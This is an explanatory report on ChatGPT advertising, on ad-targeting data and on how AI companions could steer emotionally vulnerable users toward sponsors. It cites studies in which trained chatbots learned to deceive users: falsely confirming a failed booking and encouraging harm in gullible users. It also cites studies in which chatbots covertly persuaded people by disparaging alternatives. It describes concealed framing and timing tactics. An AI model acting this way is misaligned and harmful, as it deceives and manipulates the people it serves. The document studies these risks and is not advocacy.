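OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the test covered logged-in American adults on the Free plan and Go, a low-cost subscription. People on the more expensive plans see no ads. PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US* reports that the first advertisers paid $60 per thousand views and had to commit to spending at least $200,000.

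Within six weeks, ChatGPT's advertising business had more than 600 advertisers and annualized revenue of over $100 million, according to Reuters figures in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot*. In May, OpenAI began letting American businesses buy ads themselves through an online tool. It had brought ads to Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced a launch in 31 European countries later that month. By 31 August, annualized revenue had reached $1 billion, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the number of advertisers in the "tens of thousands".

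That is still far below the company's goals, which Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) gives as $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. Even if OpenAI had earned about $83 million every month since the launch, a rate of $1 billion a year, it would have needed nearly $500 million a month from September to December to reach the 2026 goal. OpenAI therefore has a reason to allow ads in more conversations and to use more data to choose them.

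### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

An advertiser gives OpenAI a short ad and a set of "context hints", plain-language notes that users do not see. The hints describe what the advertiser offers, who may find it useful and when (Zhang, Fei and Xiao, 2026, *CHO-Bench*). A meal-kit company might write that its high-protein boxes suit people who have just started strength training.

When a user sends a message, OpenAI's system looks for ads that fit. It uses a custom language model to work out what the user wants from several messages, according to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. The eligible ads then compete in a relevance-weighted second-price auction, according to OpenAI's documentation, as summarised in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). The winning ad appears below ChatGPT's reply with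 a label.

In the textbook version of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score. The bidder with the highest result wins and pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. Suppose a meal-kit company bids $3 per click and has a relevance score of 0.9, which gives 2.7. A gym bids $4 but has a score of 0.5, which gives 2.0. The meal-kit company wins and pays about $2.22 per click, because $2.22 times 0.9 is about 2.0, the gym's result.

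Now suppose the user's past chats suggest that she wants to meet people, and the system raises the gym's relevance to 0.7. The gym's result is 2.8, so it wins and pays about $3.86 for the click. In this invented example, one detail about the user's social life changes the winner and earns the operator 74% more per click. A detail can also lower the price if it shows that the runner-up's ad is irrelevant.

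Ads can be only loosely related to a conversation. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asked ChatGPT how to build muscle and saw ads for workout services, fitness equipment and meal delivery. The user had not mentioned meals, but ChatGPT's answer had discussed protein.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much context hints help an advertiser by having four publicly available models rank ads with and without them. On average, hints moved an ad up 0.56 to 1.16 places and raised the share of ads ranked first by 5 to 14 percentage points. OpenAI's own ranking system may behave differently. Also, only one ad in each ranking had hints, so the advantage could shrink once every advertiser writes them.

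Hints matter for emotional data because they can describe a state of mind. One type that Zhang and colleagues tested covers the customer's practical, social or emotional goals. The maker of a sleep app could write that its product is for people who lie awake worrying about work and let OpenAI's system find them, without needing to see anyone's chats.

### What data the ads can draw on

OpenAI's descriptions of the data it uses to choose ads differ by date and possibly by region. In February, it said the American test matched ads with the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and interactions with ads. At the end of August, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) described narrower terms. Ads depend on the current topic, the user's general location and the type of device, and OpenAI uses past activity only if the user opts in.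 Pogorelec does not name a country, but OpenAI was launching ads in Europe at the time, so these may be the European terms.

According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, an FAQ updated in October, a setting determines whether a user sees contextual or profile-based advertising. With personalisation on, OpenAI may use past chats, saved memories and interactions with ads. With it off, OpenAI uses only the current chat and basic context such as location and language. Users have to check their settings to find out which kind of advertising they see. Personalised ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

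Advertisers can also use their own data to target ads. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026) describes tests by the news site 404 Media, which bought ads in ChatGPT. An advertiser can upload a list of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, and OpenAI checks which of them belong to ChatGPT users. The advertiser can then aim ads at those users, or exclude them if the list is too small for targeting. An OpenAI spokesperson told 404 Media that targeting requires at least 25,000 matched users and that advertisers cannot see who matched.

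The minimum prevents an advertiser from singling out one person, but a large company can still upload a list that reveals something about everyone on it. For example, a company that sells memorial keepsakes could upload the addresses of its recent customers, many of whom would be grieving. OpenAI's rules would still keep the company's ads out of conversations about the death, but the ads might well appear when the same people asked about recipes.

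OpenAI says that it never gives advertisers users' conversations or sells them users' data. Advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks. This keeps them from reading users' chats, but they can still benefit from a conversation if OpenAI matches ads to it.

Users' feelings could also influence which ads they see without anyone deciding to target those feelings. OpenAI says its system selects ads partly by their expected outcomes. If people who feel low click more often on ads for takeaway food, a system that learns from clicks could start showing them more of those ads. No public evidence shows that this happens in ChatGPT, and nobody outside the company could easily check.

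### The promise that ads do not affect answers

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's replies. The ads run on separate systems, and by default the chat model does not have access to the ad shown below its reply. To discuss an ad with the model, a user has to share it by choosing "Ask ChatGPT". If this separation works as OpenAI describes, ChatGPT's ads do not count as steering in the sense used here, because the commercial interest does not change the model's replies.

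The best outside evidence is consistent with the promise but weak. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* found that ChatGPT did not cite the advertiser as a source in 96% of cases. SE Ranking sells software for tracking such ads. An answer can favour a company without citing its website, and an advertiser in the other 4% may have deserved to be cited. A better test would compare answers to the same question before and after a company started to advertise.

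Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* describes widespread speculation among users who believe they have seen paid placements in ChatGPT's replies. This shows distrust, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has broken its promise. When ChatGPT recommends a well-known brand, a user cannot tell whether the reason is the brand's quality, its frequency in the training data or a payment. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes the similar point that users cannot audit the training that shapes the replies.

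Advertising could also affect answers without favouring any particular advertiser. In the muscle-building example, the mention of protein gave a meal-kit company a reason to advertise there. An operator that measured ad revenue could learn that answers earn more when they mention things people can buy, and train its model to mention them more often. OpenAI says that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and that it puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

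In September, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, a format announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* that lets users who click an ad talk to an agent sponsored by the business. In August, MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* had already described agents that answered questions, recommended products and collected potential customers' details. According to OpenAI's October guidance, when a user messages an advertiser through an ad, the advertiser sees only the messages the user sends it directly.

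A user who has clicked an ad has some warning that the agent works for a business. But the user may have just spent half an hour telling ChatGPT about a divorce, and the agent replies in the same app and the same conversational style. Some people may trust the agent as they trusted ChatGPT, and tell it things they would not tell a sales assistant in a shop.

### Ads and vulnerable users

OpenAI's *Ad policies*, updated on 20 November 2026, rule out ads in conversations that involve unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, including exclusive attachment to it or using it in place of human support. They also rule out ads in conversations that involve significant mental health distress, or personal vulnerability such as grief, loneliness, relationship distress and serious financial hardship. OpenAI also refuses ads for dating apps, adult companion apps, and health products that prey on distress.

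If OpenAI enforces these rules well, they protect people at many of the moments when an advertiser could most easily exploit them. But OpenAI has to detect those moments to enforce the rules. To keep ads away from lonely users, for example, it must first estimate which users are lonely. The classifiers that OpenAI and MIT ran on ChatGPT conversations already did this.

An operator could use the same label to withhold an ad or to target one. OpenAI has said it uses such judgements to block ads, and no public evidence suggests that it uses them for targeting. But its placement rules are the main safeguard against targeting, and a company can change its rules much faster than it can build a detector. Deleting the label as soon as the system has decided whether to show an ad would be safer, because nobody else in the company, and no later owner, could then use it.

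The detector will also make mistakes. NYU Stern's Center for Business and Human Rights asks how a language model can tell what counts as sensitive among the billions of personal questions people submit. OpenAI makes the task harder by requiring a judgement about whether a sensitive subject is central to the conversation, so a passing reference does not necessarily rule out ads.

The rules apply to the conversation in which an ad would appear. Suppose a user with personalisation on tells ChatGPT on Monday that she has been lonely since her divorce, and on Thursday asks where to go for a long weekend. OpenAI should show no ads on Monday, but the rules would not prevent one on Thursday, when she is planning a trip. OpenAI says in its published answers that past chats and memories can help select an ad, and it mentions no exception for feelings disclosed in those chats. It may have internal safeguards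 against using those feelings to select ads, but it does not describe them there.

OpenAI also has to make inferences about users to protect children. It does not show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s. When a user's stated age may be wrong, it estimates their age from signals such as the times of day they use ChatGPT and the topics they discuss.

Companies can quickly loosen advertising rules they set themselves, as OpenAI has done since February. Its launch announcement promised no ads near sensitive or regulated topics such as health. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, in April the company stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, though it still excluded sensitive personal conversations. In August the policy banned ads for legal services, but by November it allowed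 them for licensed professionals in the United States. There are reasonable arguments for these changes, since someone comparing dentists may welcome an ad for one.

SE Ranking ran 50,006 commercial prompts in July, and ads appeared on 29% of those about healthcare. As Search Engine Journal points out, these were commercial searches, not personal conversations about illness, and SE Ranking did not publish the prompts. The figures therefore cannot show whether OpenAI broke its own rules by placing ads in the conversations it promised to protect.

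SE Ranking also found that more than half of the ads on prompts about relationships were unrelated to the prompt. The simplest explanation is that the system matched ads badly or had few suitable ones, which would suggest that OpenAI was not yet doing much with what people write about their relationships. But a system that chose ads from a user's history would produce the same pattern, because it would match ads to the person instead of the prompt.

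### The sock-puppet audit

To test who gets ads, independent researchers Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa set up 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and races for *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published in August 2026. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the accounts held more than 127,000 conversations using 335 prompts. They received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or about three ads per hundred conversations.

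Accounts that represented people with lower incomes were more likely to get ads. The odds of seeing one fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 in median household income. If that rate holds across incomes, a $10,000 difference would lower the odds by about 18%. The researchers found no statistically significant link with race, but warned that they had too few accounts to rule one out.

The audit cannot identify the cause of the pattern. Advertisers may have targeted certain areas, the system may have assigned some audiences a higher value, or the simulated conversations may have differed in ways that attracted ads. Any of these could produce the pattern without OpenAI deciding to show more ads to poorer people. Still, the audit shows that outsiders can detect unequal treatment without access to the company's systems.

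It provides no evidence for or against emotional targeting, because the researchers varied the accounts' income and race, not their emotional state. Researchers could test for it by creating pairs of accounts with the same location and history, except that one account in each pair had also spent a month talking about loneliness. Both accounts would then ask for the same holiday tips, with personalisation on. If the lonely accounts consistently got different ads, their history had affected the selection. They would also need a third group of accounts that had talked just as much about something unemotional, since any month of conversation might change the ads.

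### What other large companies do

Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's text and voice conversations with its AI to personalise the posts and ads they see across its apps. In the company's example, someone who chats about hiking may later see ads for hiking boots. Meta left the European Union, Britain and South Korea out of the initial launch.

Meta said it would not base ads on conversations about religious or political views, sexual orientation, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. The list does not name loneliness, grief or relationship trouble, all of which appear in OpenAI's rules. Meta may treat some of these as health, but a user who writes that she has felt alone since her partner left has not obviously said anything about her health. An ad based on that conversation would also be harder to recognise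 than one in ChatGPT, because it could appear days later in another app.

Microsoft's Copilot has carried ads for longer than ChatGPT has. *AdsWorldEngine*, a paper from August 2026, describes a system that decides when a conversation offers a commercial opportunity and then picks the ads. The paper reports that in a 20-day experiment in Copilot, the system raised revenue per thousand by 22% and the share of cases with an ad by 74%. The first step is meant to avoid ads that would spoil the user's experience, but these two results measure only revenue and how often ads appear.

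Google shows ads in the AI summaries above its search results and, according to Schneier on Security, in its AI Mode for search. But *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. In March, Search Engine Land found no ads in Gemini but noted that Google had not ruled them out.

Snap has told users of My AI, the chatbot in Snapchat, that it may use what they share to personalise ads, and it began testing sponsored links in the chatbot's replies in 2023. Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that he planned to put ads in the answers of Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. Grok also offers animated companion characters, but Musk's stated plan is not evidence that they promote anything.

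Anthropic, by contrast, committed in February 2026 to keeping its assistant Claude free of ads, including sponsored links beside conversations and product placements inside them. It argued that people discuss sensitive matters with Claude and should not have to wonder whether a reply is commercially motivated. The company said it would explain its reasons if it ever reconsidered.

### Dedicated companion apps

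Many free companion apps carry ads, but outsiders can see little of how the apps choose them. Some apps use an outside ad network, such as Kontext, which needs some of the user's messages or a description of them to match an ad to the conversation. This arrangement can be less private than ChatGPT's, in which OpenAI runs both the chat and the ads. A user who trusts the app's operator may never have heard of the ad network that receives this information.

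Privacy policies show only what operators allow themselves to do with users' data. Replika has told users that it does not use the content of their conversations for advertising. Character.AI promises not to sell personal information "for monetary consideration", which doesn't rule out sharing data with an advertising partner in return for a service. The Mozilla Foundation reviewed 11 romantic chatbots in February 2024 and concluded that all but one might share or sell users' personal data.

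A promise about conversations may also not cover data about when and how often someone uses the app. An operator that shares no chats can still record that someone opened the app at 3 a.m. every night for two weeks, and share that with an analytics or advertising company. Developers in Brigham's sample reported collecting or sharing this kind of data. A promise may also no longer hold after a change of owner, as the attorneys general argued in the Character.AI sale.

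### Has anyone caught a companion steering for a sponsor?

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have shown publicly that a companion secretly changed its advice to benefit an outside sponsor. The documented ads in ChatGPT are labelled and separate from the answers. Replika has prompted users to buy pictures from their companion, but Replika was selling its own product. Researchers have made models favour sponsored products by instructing them to, so an operator could do this, but the research doesn't show that any companion operator has.

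The lack of a known case of hidden steering is only weak evidence that it does not happen, because few people have been in a position to find one. The sock-puppet audit and SE Ranking's study both looked at labelled ads in ChatGPT. Hidden steering in a companion app would be much harder to find, since a paid recommendation can look exactly like an ordinary one and the operator can remove the instruction to make it from the system prompt at any time. The operator could also steer only users who had been talking to their companion for months, and a new test account would not resemble them.

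Someone inside the company could settle the matter by releasing the system prompt or a contract with a sponsor. Outside researchers could ask long-term users to donate their chats, as the Stanford team did with Character.AI, and check whether companions recommend certain brands more often than the same underlying model does without the operator's instructions. An unexplained preference for one brand would give a regulator good reason to ask the operator for its records, though it would not prove that anyone had paid for the recommendations.

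## How could a companion turn emotional data into a sale or a decision?

A companion can influence a purchase by naming a product, by describing the user's problem so that the product seems like the answer, by making the purchase the easiest next step, or by changing, over months, what the user thinks she needs. Emotional data can help it choose the timing, subject and tone. An operator can build in this influence with anything from a one-line instruction to a specially trained model. This influence can also arise by accident when an operator trains a model to win clicks, purchases or users' approval.

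### How to measure commercial influence

Suppose a recently separated woman tells her companion at 1 a.m. that she cannot sleep. A sponsor that sells a sleep supplement by subscription pays the operator for new customers. If she subscribes, she might have done so anyway. In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Jingyi Qiu and Qiaozhu Mei therefore define commercial influence as the difference between two probabilities:

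Influence = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| P | The probability of what stands before the bar, given what stands after it | How likely a subscription is |
| x | The companion recommends the promoted product, or the user chooses it | She subscribes to the supplement |
| u | The user's preferences | She wants to sleep and dislikes seeing doctors |
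| c | The context | It is 1 a.m. and she has just written that she cannot sleep |
| π | An intervention in the system that serves a commercial interest | The operator has told the companion to promote the supplement |
| ∅ | No intervention | The companion answers as it otherwise would |
| do | Someone sets this condition deliberately and leaves everything else the same | The operator switches the promotion on or off |

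If 2 in 100 users in her position would subscribe after an ordinary conversation and 5 in 100 after the altered one, the influence is 3 percentage points. Assuming the promotion put nobody off, two of the five subscribers would have bought the supplement anyway, but even the subscribers themselves could not tell which two.

Influence in this sense can be good for the user. If the supplement works and she would not otherwise have heard of it, the payment has helped her, and Qiu and Mei accept that some commercial influence is welcome. The baseline can be hard to define, because a companion without a sponsor still has a persona that its operator chose for commercial reasons. Only the operator can easily run the same conversation with and without the intervention, since the user sees just one version.

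### Four ways to influence the sleepless user

Qiu and Mei sort commercial influence into four tiers, from easiest to hardest to detect. The most visible is product advertising, in which the companion names the supplement. It might reply that many people going through a separation sleep better with the supplement, and add a link. The operator hardly needs emotional data to pick this product, because the user has just said she cannot sleep. Emotional data is more useful for deciding when to mention it.

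*Advertising in the Age of AI Conversations*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes a rule for timing ads in chats that Duke's Ali Makhdoumi and two co-authors worked out. In each round, the platform compares the value of the best ad it could show now with the value it expects from waiting. Waiting lets the system learn more, but the user may leave. In the example, the companion could ask what is on her mind and learn that she has to face her husband's lawyer at nine. If that makes her more likely to buy, the platform has gained by waiting.

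The researchers designed the rule to match ads to users' preferences, but an operator could run the same calculation with a score for how upset someone is. Jacobin's *Intimate Advertising, the Next Frontier in AI Manipulation* describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a companion has data on a user's hobbies and stress levels and sends her a link to hiking boots when she is emotionally most ready to buy.

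Content framing needs no brand name. The companion could tell the woman that broken sleep often means the body lacks certain nutrients, and say little about how sleep tends to recover as a shock fades. In Qiu and Mei's notation, X is a way of framing the topic, and the chance of a sale is a sum over all the framings the companion might use:

P(x | u, c) = Σ P(x | X, u, c) · P(X | u, c)

The overall chance that a user chooses the product is the probability that the companion uses a given framing, multiplied by the probability that the user then does so, added up over all framings. Suppose 5% of users buy the sponsor's supplement after hearing about nutrients, and 0.5% after any other answer. If the companion talks about nutrients in 10% of such conversations, about 1% of users buy it. If the operator raises that share to 60%, purchases rise to 3.2% of users, even though the companion never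 mentions the brand.

The operator can use emotional data to choose which worry to raise. If the woman said last week that she was afraid of snapping at her children, the companion can remark that tired parents lose patience more easily. The remark is true and sounds caring, and no part of it could be labeled an ad.

Her strong feelings may also make the companion less likely to correct her. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that emotional context makes models more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users and flatter them. If she writes in despair that only a pill will get her through the week, the companion may be more likely to agree than if she had calmly asked whether supplements work.

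Behavioural redirection changes what the user does next. The companion could offer to make tomorrow night easier and show a button that starts a free trial of the supplement, which becomes a paid subscription after two weeks. Everything it says about the supplement may be accurate, but it still influences her by making the purchase a single tap, while seeing a doctor requires a phone call in the morning. The companion can also phrase the offer based on its record of which messages have moved her before.

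A companion that can shop for the user has even more power over her options. If she asks it to find something to help her sleep, it has to choose a shop or search tool, and she may never see that choice. If a shop pays to be the companion's only source, the companion won't show her any of its competitors, whereas a search page that sells the shop first place still lists them further down.

Preference shaping takes the longest. Over three months, the companion could ask every evening whether she has taken the supplement, credit it for the good nights and blame stress for the bad ones. She may come to think of herself as someone who cannot sleep without it. If she then mentions cancelling, the companion can appeal to their relationship by saying it would hate to see her go back to those nights in March.

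Once the companion has saved to memory a note that the supplement helps her, the note can affect every later conversation with no further effort. An outsider would struggle to detect the influence, because she would also keep buying the supplement if it worked. Qiu and Mei found little direct evidence of companies shaping preferences this way. They cite experiments in which conversations with language models changed people's beliefs, which makes the idea plausible but does not show that it increases sales.

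One reply can combine several tiers. A rule requiring a label beside every paid brand name would cover the link to the supplement but not the remarks about nutrients or her children.

### Where the influence enters the system

An operator can intervene most easily in the text its software assembles before each reply. It can add an instruction to the system prompt, such as to suggest a supplement if it is after midnight and a classifier has labeled the user lonely. It can also write the same preference into the companion's persona or stored memories, or schedule the companion to message the user first, for example at 12:45 the next night.

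Many chatbots search for documents and add what they find to the text the model reads. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. The software normally ranks documents by their relevance to the user's message. If the operator adds a sponsor's bid to the ranking score, the sponsor's article about nutrients can rank above a better one. The model may then summarise the article accurately, and the reply will look impartial.

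Sellers can influence a companion's web retrieval without paying its operator. Qiu and Mei cite an experiment by Nestaas and colleagues in which manipulated web content made Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend a particular camera. So a companion can pass on a seller's influence even if its operator refuses all advertising.

Auctions can determine which sponsor influences a reply. In many proposed designs, advertisers bid on individual passages as the model generates them, or on the whole reply. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, note that both designs typically expose the user's prompt to advertisers. The supplement maker would then learn that someone had written at 1 a.m. about her separation.

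Xu and colleagues propose a more private design. The model first writes an ordinary reply, and the platform then inserts labelled ads between its passages. Advertisers bid in advance on "genres" such as hotels or food and never see the conversation. The platform calculates a slot's value to an advertiser by multiplying each of the advertiser's bids by the probability that the genre fits the surrounding text, then adding the results. If the supplement maker bids 4 cents for sleep and 1 cent for relationships, and the text is 70% likely to concern sleep and 30% likely to concern relationships, the slot is worth 3.1 cents to it.

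This design does more to keep the user's words private than to protect her from influence. A genre such as "lonely at night" would let advertisers reach people in that state without seeing their chats, which the context hints in ChatGPT's ad system also keep from advertisers.

Makhdoumi and colleagues have also proposed changing the reply itself. Their system starts with the model's ordinary answer and uses advertisers' bids to adjust the wording in their favour. It limits how much the text can differ from the original so that the answer remains useful, but this limit also keeps the change too small for users to notice, which makes the advertising harder to recognise.

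An operator can build a preference into the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on selected examples. If the examples show a companion responding to complaints about sleep by talking about nutrients, the model will tend to do the same, and an investigator who reads the system prompt will find no sign of the preference. In reinforcement learning, the operator instead sets up a system that scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

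*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used clicks as the reward in training a commercial product that suggests new versions of advertisers' own text. The researchers gathered past ads that differed only in wording and trained a scoring model to predict which version drew more clicks. They then trained the ad-writing model to write text that scored highly.

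In a ten-week test with nearly 35,000 American advertisers in 2024, those with access to the new model got a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those with a model that only imitated good ads. The new model does not talk to Facebook users, and advertisers decide whether to use its suggestions. But the method requires only a measurable result to optimize, and Jiang and colleagues suggest it could also work for customer support agents.

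### How steering can arise by accident

A companion can learn to steer users without anyone planning it. Suppose an operator trains its companion by rewarding it whenever a conversation leads to a purchase. Among millions of conversations, some replies will mention a user's loneliness just before they mention a product. If those replies lead to more purchases, training will make them more common, and the operator's staff might notice only that sales have gone up.

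In an early demonstration, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small version of the language model Llama 3 on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings rather than on sales. In one setting, these users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them. The model gave safe advice at first, but within a few rounds of training it learned to encourage the harmful behavior.

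The researchers then made only 2% of the users reward harmful encouragement. These users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. The model learned to give the vulnerable users harmful encouragement and nearly everyone else proper advice, without being told to treat them differently. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Companion users often reveal how much they depend on the companion, so a model trained this way could find similar cues in their chats.

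Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the chatbot's training data, which helped in some settings and backfired in others. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. Filtering stopped the lying, but the chatbot began to talk users out of the trip.

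The researchers built these settings to reward harm and used a language model to play the users, so the results show what training can do but not how often it happens. Simulated users can also behave differently from people. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that real users were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, while simulated users were more sycophantic than the models.

Real users' ratings seem to have contributed to a milder problem in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, and that it believed this and other changes had together weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the update was slightly off,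 but the users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI released it. The company began to withdraw it three days later.

A companion that encourages impulsive decisions would suit many sponsors, although OpenAI was not trying to sell anything with the update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people trusted sycophantic models more, and it argues that developers have little incentive to curb behaviour that keeps users engaged. *Position* (2026) calls sycophancy a predictable result of training on ratings that reward affirmation.

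Later research made sales the goal. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write product pitches that simulated customers preferred. In one version of the training, these customers chose the trained Llama model's pitches over the original's in about 56% of comparisons, and human judges did so at almost the same rate. The share of Llama's pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%, despite instructions to be truthful. The other model, Qwen, also misrepresented products more often after training, but its sales hardly improved. The effect was small and did not extend to every task. When the researchers trained Llama to write popular social media posts, its posts contained less disinformation than before.

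### Operators that are not advertisers

The companion's maker can use the same methods to sell its own product. In *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions*, a doctoral thesis in law, Boine (2025) describes her first minutes with Replika. Three minutes and 16 messages after she downloaded the app, the companion wrote that it missed her and asked to send a selfie. Although she had set the relationship to friendship, it then sent a blurred, sexually graphic picture with an invitation to subscribe to see it clearly. Boine suspects that the aim was to arouse users by surprise so that they would pay.

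Figueroa argues that such prompts imitate the tone and timing of care, so users do not recognise them as sales pitches. The app appealed to the relationship, but it had collected very little information about Boine in 16 messages and may have sent many new users the same prompt. Her experience is therefore weak evidence that Replika used emotional data to sell subscriptions. The company's advertising referred to feelings more explicitly. Boine reports that three nonprofits complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about Replika's Facebook ads, some of which addressed people who were "feeling lonely" or "suffering after the breakup".

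A chatbot's owner may want to change what users believe. Three incidents in 2025 involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, show how much a few lines of instructions can change a chatbot's answers. In February, users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the line. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, and xAI said that someone had changed its prompt without authorisation. In July, the company itself instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and praising Hitler, and xAI deleted the instruction.

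These incidents do not show that Musk ordered the changes. People noticed them because Grok posted some absurd replies in public, whereas companions talk to their users in private. Operators can also use the same control to protect users, as OpenAI did when it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce flattery while it prepared to withdraw the April update.

A political campaign that sponsored a companion could use what the companion knew about users' worries. If the sleepless woman is afraid that she cannot afford childcare on her own, the companion could bring up childcare whenever she mentions the election, and avoid subjects on which the campaign's candidate is weak. In El and Zou's election task, training Llama to win over simulated voters raised its win rate to about 55%, and the share of its messages containing disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%. But there is reason to doubt sweeping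 claims about psychological targeting. Jacobin notes that many claims about Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that profiled Facebook users for political campaigns, turned out to be exaggerated.

Employers and insurers may want a user to decide against something. An employer that provides a companion for its staff could benefit if the companion blames exhaustion on personal habits and rarely suggests asking for fewer hours. A health insurer could reward its companion for keeping users satisfied and claims low. The companion might then learn to reassure the sleepless woman that she does not need a therapist, much as the booking chatbot learned to talk users out of their trips. Both examples are hypothetical, although Boine notes that some employers already use personal information from data brokers for background checks.

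Governments can influence chatbots without owning or sponsoring them. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values" in the content their systems produce. A government that imposed such rules on companions could affect conversations about marriage, religion or having children. It would not need to see anyone's emotional data if the companion adapted the message to each user.

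## Do chatbots steer people to sponsored products when told to?

Chatbots do steer people to sponsored products when told to, at least in experiments. A chatbot told to promote certain e-books got 61% of people to pick one, compared with 22% for a search page that put such books at the top. Most participants didn't notice the steering, and labels made no clear difference. Most language models will favour a sponsor at the user's expense even when the operator only suggests it, though some do so far more than others. This evidence comes from short encounters with unfamiliar chatbots, so it applies to companions only indirectly.

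### The e-book experiments

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles, priced from about $3 to $10, and picked one to receive. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Because the marking was random, the sponsored books were, on average, no better or worse than the rest.

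Participants used one of five versions of the shop. In four of them, participants chatted with one of five models, which searched the catalogue for them. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

| Version | What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | A search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
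| Chat placement | A chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | A chatbot with instructions to talk people into sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | The same, with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | A chatbot with instructions to persuade people without letting them notice | 40.7% | 9.5% |

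Putting sponsored books first had very little effect. People using the search page chose them no more often than chance would predict, and the chatbot that only changed the order of the books did not do significantly better. Telling the chatbot to actively persuade people raised the share of sponsored choices by 34 percentage points over reordering alone. The instruction to persuade therefore mattered far more than the switch from a search page to a conversation. This suggests that an ad outside the answer, as in ChatGPT, influences people much less than a sponsorship that shapes the answer, although none of the five versions tested copied ChatGPT's format.

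The models persuaded people partly by praising the sponsored books. They used superlatives or emotional language for almost all of them, and wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. They also made the unsponsored books sound less appealing. They were 55 percentage points more likely to attach a caveat or warning to an unsponsored book than to a sponsored one, and 42 points more likely to give it a flat description that offered no reason to read it. They rarely made outright false claims.

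Salvi and colleagues found that talking down the alternatives predicted success better than any kind of praise did. The only praise with a clear link to success was tying a book to the reader's own tastes. These are correlations, because the models picked their tactics during each conversation, and some readers may have both drawn more persuasion and been easier to persuade.

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the five versions. The researchers conclude that the chatbots had really convinced participants, since people who had merely given in would have taken the money. The test is weak because the average title in the catalogue cost $7.40 and about two-thirds of participants still preferred $1, so most of them cannot have cared much about the book they had picked. People may be easier to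 sway when they care so little about the choice.

Everyone had to choose a book, and the chatbots changed which one people chose without making them more willing to keep it when offered cash. A sponsor whose sleep supplement competes with nine others would benefit from that influence, but the experiments do not show that a chatbot can sell a supplement to someone who would otherwise have bought none.

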